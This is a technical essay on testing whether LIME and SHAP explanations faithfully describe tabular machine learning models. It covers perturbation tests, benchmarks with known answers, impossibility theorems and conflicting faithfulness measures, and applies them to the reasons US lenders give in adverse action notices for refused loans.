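Random scores would have a rank correlation of about zero, so both methods pick up something real about the models, though not much on the wine data. The easiest check compares the highest-scoring feature with the lowest. Random scores would fail it half the time, and the explanations still failed it for a fifth to a quarter of the wines. Spieker and colleagues attribute this to the correlated chemical features. The last row shows that even where the order of the features is about right, an analyst can't assume that a bar twice as long means twice the effect of a small change.

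The 76 per cent failure rate covers only the comparisons in which SHAP gave two housing models different top features, about 600 of 6,000 (10 per cent). A pair passes only if both models have the expected sensitivity, so deciding each model's result by a coin toss would fail 75 per cent of pairs. SHAP's result is therefore no better than chance, and the researchers suggest that differences between the explanations of near-best models often come from the explanation method and not from the models.

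That may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper describes the check in two ways. The first requires each model to be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. The second requires each model to be more sensitive to its own top feature than to the other model's top feature. Suppose model A's prediction moves by 0.5 for income and 0.4 for latitude, and model B's by 0.6 and 0.7. Each chart correctly puts its own model's more influential feature first, so the pair passes the second version. But it fails the first version, because B responds more to income than A does. The 16 housing models are also very similar. The researchers trained each randomised model with four different seeds, so many are probably near copies. Near copies tend to have different top features only when two features almost tie, and a small shift can't be expected to separate such features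 reliably.

### A small shift suits LIME better than SHAP

LIME did slightly better than SHAP on most of these checks. But a small shift measures the slope near the instance, which is almost what LIME measures with binning off, whereas SHAP's scores are shares of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. Suppose a linear model of house values, in thousands of dollars, adds 40 for each standard deviation of income and 20 for each standard deviation of house size. In one neighbourhood, income is 0.1 standard deviations above average and house size is 2 standard deviations above.

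| | Income | House size |
|---|---|---|
| LIME score, without binning | 40 | 20 |
| SHAP score | 4 | 40 |
| Change when the feature rises by half a standard deviation | +20 | +10 |
| Change when the feature returns to its average | −4 | −40 |

Both explanations are exactly right. LIME passes if the analyst tests them with a small shift, and SHAP passes if she sets each feature to its average, but each gets the order backwards on the other test. LIME's lead in rank correlation (0.711 against 0.626 on housing, 0.313 against 0.290 on wine) is therefore not good evidence that it is more faithful. SHAP may score lower partly because the test checks something that SHAP doesn't measure.

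Spieker and colleagues also removed features one after another, from the highest score down and then from the lowest score up, and compared how far the prediction fell. This test is closer to what SHAP measures. On the housing data, the prediction fell clearly further for every model when they started with the features SHAP ranked highest. On the wine data, the difference was smaller but in the same direction.

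The size of the shift matters especially for tree models. As with the lender's step model, a very small shift may have no effect, and a larger one may cross several thresholds at once. The researchers say their results are sensitive to the size of the shift, which they chose after preliminary experiments without testing a full range. An analyst can do better by choosing a meaningful shift, such as the amount of debt a loan applicant could realistically pay off in six months.

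### Inputs that can't exist

Changing one feature while holding the rest fixed can produce impossible records. In the housing data, a change in longitude can move a coastal neighbourhood into the Pacific. In the wine data, raising only free sulphur dioxide can make it exceed total sulphur dioxide, which includes it. The model still returns a prediction for such records, but nothing in its training determined what that prediction should be.

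A perturbation test can confirm the mistakes of LIME and SHAP because all three run the model on impossible records. In the earlier example of the bureau flag that always accompanies a missed payment, both methods gave the missed payment a positive score and the flag a smaller negative one. If an analyst deletes only the missed payment, the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.1. If she deletes only the flag, it rises from 0.6 to 0.9. These changes imply the same signs and order as the charts. But both methods and the test rely on predictions for applicants who have one of the two marks without the other, and no such applicants exist.

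The test result is accurate for the function that the lender fitted. If the bureau deleted a flag by mistake, the model would return 0.9. But the result doesn't show how the model behaves on the people it normally scores. To find that out, the analyst should change linked columns together and compare each altered record with real ones before running the model on it.

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, discuss another remedy, called remove-and-retrain. The researcher deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on the rest and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained without the deleted features, leaving them out doesn't produce strange inputs. However, the test no longer examines the original model. If the lender deletes the missed-payment column and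 retrains, the new model can use the bureau flag and will be just as accurate, which makes missed payments look unimportant even if the original model used nothing else. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining can give inaccurate results when features are highly correlated.

### Benchmarks with known answers

On real data, there is no correct explanation to compare a chart with. Liu and colleagues therefore built XAI-Bench, a library that generates artificial data from known distributions, such as a multivariate normal distribution in which the user sets the correlation between features. Because the distribution is known, the software can calculate the exact average prediction when any set of features is held fixed, and from those averages the exact Shapley values. It then measures how well an explanation method's scores correlate with these values. This is a good check of how accurately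 a package estimates Shapley values and how correlated features affect the estimates, but a method that estimates slopes may do badly on it even if it describes the model accurately.

XAI-Bench also has a measure called faithfulness, which is the Pearson correlation between the features' scores and the absolute change in the prediction when each feature is removed one at a time. As printed, the formula takes the absolute value of the change but keeps the sign of the score. Suppose removing three features changes a prediction by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and an explanation correctly scores them 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4, because the third feature pushed the prediction down. The correlation is only about 0.18, but it would be 1 without the minus sign. The result of such a measure can therefore depend on whether the software drops the signs of the scores first.

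In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) discuss a more basic criticism of artificial data, which they credit to Faber and colleagues. The person who generates the data knows which features determine the labels, but the model may have learnt something else. If the labels depend on features A and B, and C and D are closely correlated with them, a model can be very accurate using only C and D. The benchmark will then fail an explanation that correctly ranks C and D first and pass one that wrongly ranks A and B first.

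Agarwal and colleagues generate data in which accurate models have no such alternative. Their generator creates several widely separated clusters, with independent features inside each one. For each cluster, it draws a random mask that selects which features affect the labels there. They prove that any accurate model trained on these data will follow the masks, so the mask can serve as the correct explanation.

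That seems fair for LIME with a narrow kernel, but it's less clear for SHAP, because SHAP's hybrids take some of their values from background records, which may come from other clusters. A feature can be switched off in the instance's own cluster and still help to determine which cluster a hybrid is nearest to. Changing the feature could then change the hybrid's prediction, so a nonzero SHAP score would be correct even though the mask implies a score of zero.

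*XAI-Units* (2025) is a more recent benchmark, built from unit tests. In software engineering, a unit test is a small check of one piece of behaviour for which the programmer already knows the correct result.

### Why coefficients are not the answer key

Another way to get a known answer is to explain a model that people can read. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, trained logistic regressions on three datasets: medical records used to predict diabetes, measurements of genuine and forged banknotes, and measurements of cells from breast tumours. They explained every test case with LIME and KernelSHAP and calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the model's weights. The averages were:

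| Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.976 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | −0.073 |
| Breast tumours | 0.986 | 0.272 |

Potyka and colleagues conclude that SHAP doesn't seem to capture the classifier's behaviour at all, and suspect that its reliance on sampling is the cause. But sampling can't explain the low correlation for banknotes, because those results list only four features and KernelSHAP evaluates all 16 of their coalitions.

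The more likely cause is that accurate SHAP scores shouldn't be expected to match the weights. In a linear model, SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average, and the same holds for a logistic regression explained in log-odds. If one patient is above average wherever another is below it by the same amount, their SHAP scores have opposite signs and rank the features in reverse order. A rank correlation of 0.6 with the weights for the first patient therefore means −0.6 for the second. When the data are symmetrical around the average, these pairs cancel out, and accurate Shapley values have an average correlation of zero with the weights. Real data are not quite symmetrical and the researchers explained probabilities rather than log-odds, so the averages won't be exactly zero, but values between −0.07 and 0.27 are roughly what a correct method should produce.

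For one woman in the diabetes data, LIME gives body mass index a positive score (0.063), but SHAP gives it a negative one (−0.006). Body mass index has a large positive weight (2.855), and this woman's is slightly below average, so one would expect the score SHAP gives.

*To trust or not to trust an explanation*, the 2021 paper that introduced the LEAF evaluation software, describes how LEAF converts a SHAP explanation into a linear model by dividing each score by the feature's distance from the background value. If the model being explained is linear, this recovers each coefficient exactly, unless the distance is zero. If Potyka and colleagues had made the same conversion, most of SHAP's apparent failure would probably have disappeared.

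There are other reasons not to treat coefficients as the correct local explanation. They depend on units, so measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its coefficient by a thousand and may move income to the top of a ranking by coefficient size. They are also the same for every applicant, so explaining why a logistic regression accepts one and refuses another requires the applicants' own feature values.

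Potyka and colleagues do have an argument for slopes. They call an explanation quantitatively faithful if the scores $s$ predict the effect of any small change $h$ in the features,

$$f(x+h)=f(x)+h^{\top}s+e(h)$$

with an error $e(h)$ that shrinks faster than $h$ does. They prove that for a smooth model the gradient is the only explanation with this property. The proof is correct, but the requirement is very nearly the definition of a gradient, so anyone who wants to know how an applicant differs from the average has no reason to accept it. They acknowledge that what scores ought to represent is a philosophical question. The result is also no help with tree ensembles, which have no usable gradient.

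Analysts often judge LIME by how closely its surrogate reproduces the model's predictions. Suppose a credit model has learnt to give low scores to everyone from one ethnic group, most of whose members have low incomes. A surrogate that uses only income may match the model's predictions well, and its chart would make the model look unbiased. A high $R^2$ therefore does not show that the surrogate uses the same features as the model.

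### Measures of faithfulness that conflict

If different tests favour different methods, an analyst who runs several tests will often get conflicting results. For example, *To trust or not to trust an explanation* explains a random forest's prediction about one person's caffeine use, keeping the four most important features of each explanation.

| Measure (1 is best) | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
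| Local fidelity: matches the model's classifications of artificial cases near the instance | 0.762 | 0.375 |
| Local concordance: matches the model's prediction for the instance itself | 0.78 | 0.949 |

LIME does better in the first comparison and SHAP in the second. According to the paper, local fidelity may be biased towards LIME, which chooses its surrogate by minimising the error on such artificial cases. SHAP has a similar advantage in the second comparison, since its scores for all the features add up to the prediction by construction. It fell slightly short of a perfect result only because the researchers dropped six of the ten features.

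The researchers also tested whether explanations show how to change a decision. LEAF uses the explanation to work out the smallest change that should bring the prediction to the boundary between two classes, then makes that change and runs the model. For a 49-year-old smoker with a predicted heart risk of 0.81, LEAF used SHAP's explanation to change three features, including lowering systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5. The model's prediction fell to about 0.49, almost exactly on the boundary. The researchers picked this case because it worked well. On the caffeine data, explanations were reliable guides to changing the predictions of linear and logistic models and, with SHAP, moderately reliable for forests. They were poor guides for neural networks, whichever method produced them.

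*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, a 2023 workshop paper, compared measures of faithfulness for local explanations of tabular classifiers and found that they disagree. It concludes that this leaves users unsure how to choose the most faithful explanation. This is a serious problem for anyone using an evaluation package to choose between LIME and SHAP explanations, because the result may depend on the measure used.

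Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain why in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, which shows that three common measures can each reverse the ranking given by another. Two of them use a short list of features taken from an explanation. Sufficiency measures how far the prediction falls when the model sees only the listed features, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when only the listed features are removed, so a large fall is good.

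A small model shows how they can differ. Suppose the risk of default starts at 0.1. It rises by 0.5 if the applicant has a missed payment, a court judgment or both, and by 0.3 if debt is high. An applicant with all three has a risk of 0.9.

| Reason given | Risk with only this feature | Fall (sufficiency) | Risk without this feature | Fall (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
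| High debt | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The missed payment is the better reason by sufficiency, since it accounts for more of the risk by itself. High debt is better by comprehensiveness, because the court judgment would keep the risk at 0.9 even without the missed payment. Neither measure is wrong. An applicant who wants to know what she could fix would care more about comprehensiveness, while a manager checking whether one reason is enough to justify a refusal would care more about sufficiency.

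The third measure, infidelity, checks the size of the scores. It is the average squared gap between the change that the scores predict and the change that actually happens when someone alters the features:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a random alteration, and the result depends on which alterations the evaluator includes. For the same applicant, compared with somebody who has none of the three problems, SHAP gives the missed payment and the judgment scores of 0.25 each and the debt 0.3. A second explanation, which scores each feature by the effect of removing it alone, gives them 0, 0 and 0.3. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the second explanation is exactly right and SHAP is wrong about two features. If she removes the missed payment and the judgment together, the risk falls by 0.5, which is the sum of their SHAP scores,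 while the second explanation implies no change.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures can conflict in this way without any of them being broken, because "accurately reflects the model" is an incomplete requirement. To test it, evaluators have to decide what the explanation claims about the model, which changes to the input bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They should justify those choices by what the explanation is for. If it is for a legal notice to a refused applicant, the justification should include the rules on what the notice must contain. This seems right, so a faithfulness score has little value without a description of the test.

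It also affects how to read large benchmarks. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) evaluated LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation removes or replaces features one at a time and scores each by how much the prediction changes. One of the study's two faithfulness measures also changes features and compares the effect with their scores, so feature ablation is likely to do well on it for the same reason that LIME does well on small shifts.

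The study more usefully compares cases that every model classified correctly with cases that every model got wrong. Pereira and colleagues found that explanation quality did not always follow prediction accuracy. The dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features seemed to matter more. A lender therefore can't assume that an accurate model's charts are faithful, or that the chart for a mistaken decision is bad.

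### What a SHAP score can't reveal about nearby inputs

People often use SHAP to answer questions about small changes, such as whether a longer loan would raise an applicant's predicted risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP can't, in general, answer such questions.

A single feature is enough to see why. Suppose a model predicts default from the length of a loan, and the background data consist half of 12-month loans and half of 60-month loans. An applicant has asked for 36 months. Three possible models, with straight lines between the values shown, are:

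| Length of loan in months | 12 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With one feature, the SHAP score is the prediction minus the average prediction over the background, which is $0.5-0.3=0.2$ for all three models. Under model A the applicant should ask for a shorter loan, under model B for a longer one, and under model C a few months either way make no difference. The score can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the predictions at 12, 36 and 60 months.

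Two models can also have different SHAP scores for this loan even if small changes to it affect their predictions in the same way. A fourth model could match model A from 30 to 42 months but predict 0.7 at 12 months and 0.9 at 60. Its average prediction would be 0.8 and its SHAP score −0.3.

The theorem extends this to any number of features. It applies to attribution methods with two properties. The first, completeness, is SHAP's sum rule. The second, linearity, concerns models that simply add up a separate function of each feature, and requires each feature's score to depend only on that feature's own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients. The theorem also needs three conditions:

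- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the instance.
- The background data include values outside the neighbourhood that the analyst is asking about.
- The family of models is flexible enough to include functions with any behaviour of interest near the instance and straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose an analyst uses the score to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. Her sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models of the first kind, that she correctly identifies them, and her specificity is the same for the second kind. Under the conditions above,

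$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than guessing. If she answers "rising" 80 per cent of the time when she sees a score of 0.2, she is right about model A 80 per cent of the time and about model B 20 per cent of the time. A biased coin would do equally well.

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a positive SHAP score doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and that a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature. They cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that is invalid under the theorem.

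### How far the theorem reaches

A theorem about all the models in a family may not describe the ones people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested small neural networks on five tabular datasets and convolutional networks on three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. They changed one feature of a test case in steps, up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, to see how the network actually behaved. Then they checked whether someone could have used the explanations to predict whether to raise or lower the feature, and whether the network was sensitive to it.

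SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the gradient did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did on images. The researchers sampled LIME's artificial cases close to the instance, so LIME was measuring roughly what the test measured. Its results may not hold with the LIME package's default settings.

The theorem explains only part of SHAP's failure. To decide whether raising a feature would raise the output, the researchers checked whether its SHAP score was above a threshold. This test goes wrong even for a linear model if the person's value for that feature is below average. They chose this test because published applications use it, so the experiments are good evidence against a common practice, but weaker evidence that no careful reading of SHAP could work on trained networks.

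The theorem doesn't prevent SHAP from doing what Lundberg and Lee designed it to do, which is to divide the gap between a prediction and the average among the features. In the loan example, 0.2 correctly measures how much this applicant's choice of a 36-month loan raised the prediction above the average. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, whose scores need not add up to any particular total, but this doesn't guarantee that LIME works. It also doesn't apply to linear models, for which an analyst who knows the background average can recover the slope from a SHAP score. Tree ensembles produce steps rather than sloping lines, so they don't meet the theorem's exact conditions, but versions of models A and B built with steps have the same problem.

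It also assumes that the analyst has only the scores for one instance. If she also computes the SHAP score for a 42-month loan, she gets 0.3 for model A and 0.1 for model B and can tell the models apart. But the difference between the two SHAP scores is just the difference between the two predictions, which she could have read from the model directly.

Correlated features can cause problems even in much simpler models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also proves an impossibility result, for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features instead of single ones, which supports treating a missed payment and its matching flag as one feature.

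The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to state the question precisely and then run the model as often as it takes to answer it. To find out whether a model responds to a feature, the analyst alters the feature at random within the range she cares about and watches for a change. This can miss a response confined to a very narrow range, so their guarantee assumes a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. For one feature, a range of $\delta$ and a response of at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of detecting the response with $n$ runs is

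$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and the test never gives a false alarm. With $L=1$, a range of 0.05 and a response of 0.01, five runs give a 92 per cent chance. Varying many features together is much more expensive. For ten features, the researchers put the cost of over 90 per cent sensitivity at about 20,000 runs. That is still fewer than KernelSHAP needs for one chart with ten features and 100 background records, which takes about 100,000.

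The formula doesn't cover tree ensembles, because their output jumps at thresholds, but these models allow a more thorough test of a single feature. When only that feature changes, the output can change only where one of the trees splits on it, and the model stores every split. The analyst can therefore run the model once in each interval between neighbouring thresholds and get every prediction the applicant could receive by changing that feature alone.

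## Checking the reasons given for a refused loan

In the United States, lenders send a refused applicant a letter, called an adverse action notice, with a few reasons such as "length of employment" or "insufficient number of credit references provided". If a machine learning model made the decision, the lender may have used SHAP or LIME to pick those reasons. The letter usually leaves out the feature scores, so the applicant has even less to check than the analyst did.

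### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended it in 1976, and Regulation B sets out the details. The statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action", as quoted in WBK Firm's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. The regulation's official interpretation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. Shanklin and colleagues take this as a legal requirement of faithfulness, so a reason that merely sounds right does not satisfy it.

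The rules are loose in other ways. According to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), they do not prescribe a method for finding the principal reasons, and they discourage lenders from giving more than four. Lenders do not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, or even whether it was too high or too low.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, applied the duty to machine learning in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The agency confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing a loan even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It also reminded lenders to validate any method that approximates a model, but did not specify how to do so. A second circular followed in 2023.

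Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, including the 2022 circular, and Shanklin and colleagues report that the second was withdrawn the same year. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, one of the bureau's grounds was that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce compliance burdens. The Act and the official interpretation did not change, so lenders must still give accurate reasons.

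A more recent rule also did not change the duty. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026. They remove the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its results, whatever the lender intended. Shanklin and colleagues note that the notice requirement and the ban on deliberately treating people differently remain.

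### From scores to a short list

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 0.10. Approved applicants average 0.08, and the model gives this applicant 0.22. With approved applicants as the background data, SHAP divides the gap of 0.14 like this:

| Feature | SHAP score |
|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | +0.06 |
| Recent credit applications | +0.05 |
| Payments 30 days late | +0.04 |
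| Payments 60 days late | +0.03 |
| Payments 90 days late | +0.02 |
| Age of oldest account | +0.01 |
| Years in current job | −0.07 |

The lender can turn these scores into a letter in five steps:

1. Drop the features that lowered the risk. Years in the current job goes, because it helped the applicant.
2. Add up the scores of related features. The three kinds of late payment together score 0.09.
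3. Sort what is left and keep four at most. Late payments now come first, followed by card use, recent applications and the age of the oldest account.
4. Match each one to a reason code, a standard phrase that an applicant can understand.
5. Add any reason from outside the model, such as a policy of refusing everyone with a bankruptcy on file.

Without the second step, card use would come first and late payments would start in third place. Mistakes in the first step are worse. If the software ignores the signs when it sorts the scores by size, years in the current job comes first. "Length of employment" is one of the standard phrases in Regulation B, and the lender does not have to say whether it counted for or against the applicant. She would conclude that she had not been in her job long enough, and would probably find that entirely believable, even though her long service was the strongest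 point in her favour.

### Testing whether the stated reasons were the real ones

Some commercial tools do sort by absolute size. Blattner and colleagues included one in their study, which the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab carried out with researchers at Stanford. The study was published in April 2022 and updated in July 2023, so its tools are several years old.

The researchers used credit reports for just over 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 44 features, and two models they call "complex", an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, on all 652. The researchers and five companies then named four drivers of the decision for each of 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model would refuse at a threshold of 10 per cent. They produced nine sets of answers, six using SHAP and three using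 LIME.

Nobody knew the true drivers, so the researchers devised two tests and compared each tool with four features chosen at random:

- **Nearest neighbours.** They looked for other applicants with similar values on the four named features. If those features really explain the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbours too.
- **Perturbation.** They moved the four features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell.

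The results below are averages. "Raw SHAP" covers the four SHAP tools that picked the largest positive scores.

| Models and tools | Neighbours the model would accept | Change in predicted risk | Applicants who move below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, raw SHAP | 4% | −0.04 | 13% |
| Complex, LIME | 28% | +0.01 | 3% |
| Complex, random features | 33% | 0.00 | 2% |
| Logistic regression, raw SHAP | 9% | −0.07 | 9% |
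| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −0.12 | 16% |
| Logistic regression, random features | 27% | +0.01 | 2% |

On the complex models, raw SHAP clearly found features connected with the refusals, while LIME did little better than chance. The two SHAP tools that sorted by absolute size did much worse than the other four, and the published averages imply that the model would accept about 19 per cent of their neighbours. Two of the three LIME tools also sorted by absolute size, which may explain part of LIME's poor result. Sorting by absolute size can't explain the whole result, because even the best LIME tool had 20 per cent of neighbours accepted, compared with only 6 per cent for the worst raw SHAP tool.

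On the logistic regression, SHAP did better with neighbours and LIME did better with perturbation. The researchers suggest that LIME benefits there from fitting a linear model. The perturbation test may also favour LIME, as small shifts favoured it with the house values.

Each test can also pass a false reason. The credit bureau flag always accompanies a missed payment, but model A uses only the missed payment. If a tool gives the flag as the reason, the nearest neighbours all have flags, so they all have missed payments too, and model A refuses them. The flag passes the test although the model never uses it, and naming it would break the rule that reasons must come from factors the lender scored. Perturbation would catch this mistake, because deleting the flag leaves the prediction unchanged. But perturbation can pass other false reasons, because it can run the model on combinations that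 never occur. A lender would do well to require a reason to pass both tests.

### Whether different tools name the same reasons

For the logistic regression, two raw SHAP tools agreed on an average of 2.4 of the four drivers, but for the complex models they agreed on only 1.8. Two LIME tools agreed on 1.1 for the logistic regression and 0.3 for the complex models. An applicant refused by a complex model could therefore get letters giving rather different reasons from two lenders that use the same model and good software.

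Blattner and colleagues say that most disagreements between the good tools on complex models disappear when related features count as one, but their figures support this only for the crudest grouping. When they grouped features by what they describe, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, agreement between raw SHAP tools rose from 1.8 to 2.25, which removes about a fifth of the disagreement. Agreement reached 3.1 when they grouped features by type of loan, but that scheme has only four categories, so tools can easily agree by chance, and even the LIME tools reached 2.4. Their separate analysis of correlations gives the claim some support, since the features that raw SHAP tools identified were much more closely related than randomly chosen ones.

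The study's data provider had hidden many feature names, so the researchers could not test how lenders turn the drivers of a decision into the reason codes in a refusal letter. They followed the study in December 2023 with a policy paper, which, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), covers how market practice and regulation might adjust to machine learning. The policy paper did not establish which test a lender should use, a question Shanklin and colleagues took up in 2026.

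### Three explanations and three winners

Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a different explanation of the same decision scores best on each of the three measures from the last section. These are infidelity (the gap between predicted and actual changes in the model's output), sufficiency (how far the output falls when only the named features are kept) and comprehensiveness (how far it falls when only those features are removed).

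In their example, four features are present and the model's output is 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation scores the four features, and its top two count as the reasons:

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Reasons | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
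| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation predicts the effect of each single removal perfectly, so its infidelity is zero. But the two features it gives as reasons, 1 and 2, produce an output of only 1 by themselves, because feature 1 depends on the others for its large effect. The third explanation ranks feature 1 third, yet removing features 3 and 4 together eliminates nearly all of the output. A lender could choose any of the three explanations and cite a published measure to support it.

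Shanklin and colleagues show that eight such measures share one structure:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

The three parts correspond to the choices described in the last section. The distribution $\nu$ supplies the comparisons $\omega$, the rule $\ell$ scores the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness uses one comparison, the applicant without the named features, and a large fall in the model's output scores well.

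The two FinRegLab tests also make a comparison and check the model's response. The perturbation test improves four of the refused applicant's values, and a fall in predicted risk counts in the explanation's favour. The nearest-neighbour test uses another real applicant, and the explanation does well if that applicant is also refused. These differences are why the tests can disagree about LIME on the logistic regression.

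### One bank's procedure

To see how far the law settles these choices, Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Vijayan Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure first groups related features into factors that an applicant would recognise. It then compares the applicant with one approved reference profile and divides the difference in their log-odds among the factors with Baseline Shapley, a version of SHAP that uses a single background record. It gives the factors with the largest shares as the reasons for refusal.

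With a fixed reference and a dozen factors, the lender can calculate exact SHAP values in only 4,096 model runs. The reasons in the letter would then stay the same on a rerun, whereas the German Credit applicant's top three changed when the background records were redrawn.

The procedure also contains an implicit faithfulness test. Suppose the lender replaces various groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, using KernelSHAP's weights, and records for each group how far the score falls and what proportion of the letter's reasons the group contains. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, among letters of a fixed length, the procedure picks the one for which these two numbers are most closely correlated. They then ask whether the legal setting justifies two choices behind the test, the reference profile and the treatment of interactions.

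They conclude that a reference close to the passing score suits this setting. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and one purpose of the law is to show people where they fell short. One method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their example uses a much stronger profile, with every feature at its favourable 75th percentile.

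The difference can change which reason comes first. Suppose each missing year of credit history adds 0.1 to the log-odds of default and each percentage point of card use adds 0.02. The applicant has four years of history and uses 80 per cent of her card limit.

| Reference profile | Share for short history | Share for high card use |
|---|---|---|
| Just approved: 5 years, 40% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Very strong: 20 years, 20% | 1.6 | 1.2 |

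When she is compared with the stronger profile, the letter lists her short history first, although it is only one year shorter than that of people who got the loan. She can only wait for it to grow, and her real problem, high card use, comes second. Still, the law does not require the closer reference. The official interpretation also accepts the average of all applicants as a benchmark.

How to treat interactions remains an open question. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

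| Factor | Baseline Shapley share | Fall if this factor alone improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. But lowering her card use would help this applicant more than fixing either, and if the bureau had recorded her card use wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much improving each one alone would help doesn't always work either. If two factors each trigger the same penalty, like the missed payment and the court judgment in the last section, fixing only one wouldn't remove the penalty, so the ranking would leave out both.

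A letter with four reasons would name all the factors in this example, so the conflict matters only when the serious factors outnumber the reasons a letter can give, as they often will in a model with hundreds of features. Shanklin and colleagues leave the other two parts of the test, the response and the way of combining results, for future work. A lender therefore has good grounds for its choice of reference but no settled way to decide which of several interacting factors to name.

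### Whether to use a readable model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid much of this difficulty by using a model that people can understand directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched a model everywhere would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a refused applicant can't tell whether theirs is one of them. This argument is strongest against surrogate models such as LIME's. SHAP's scores can be exactly right, but they describe only one aspect of the model's behavior.

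Rudin also denies that readable models generally have to be less accurate. She says the difference is often small when the data are well prepared and come in tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Her best-known example is a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs equally well.

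The usual reply is that complex models find patterns that simpler ones miss, and that good tools can identify the reasons for their decisions. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (2021) describes machine learning as a viable challenger to traditional credit models, partly because people see it as more accurate. Its authors' affiliations include H2O.ai and SolasAI, which supplied tools for the FinRegLab study and so have a commercial interest in the answer. The FinRegLab study reports accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.

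| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
| Six models built by participating companies | 20 to 1,306 | 0.844 to 0.871 |

XGBoost ranks about five more pairs in every hundred correctly than logistic regression, which is a worthwhile gain for a lender. But the comparison does not test Rudin's claim properly, because XGBoost had about 15 times as many features. The small neural network, which used the same 44 features as logistic regression, did worse than it.

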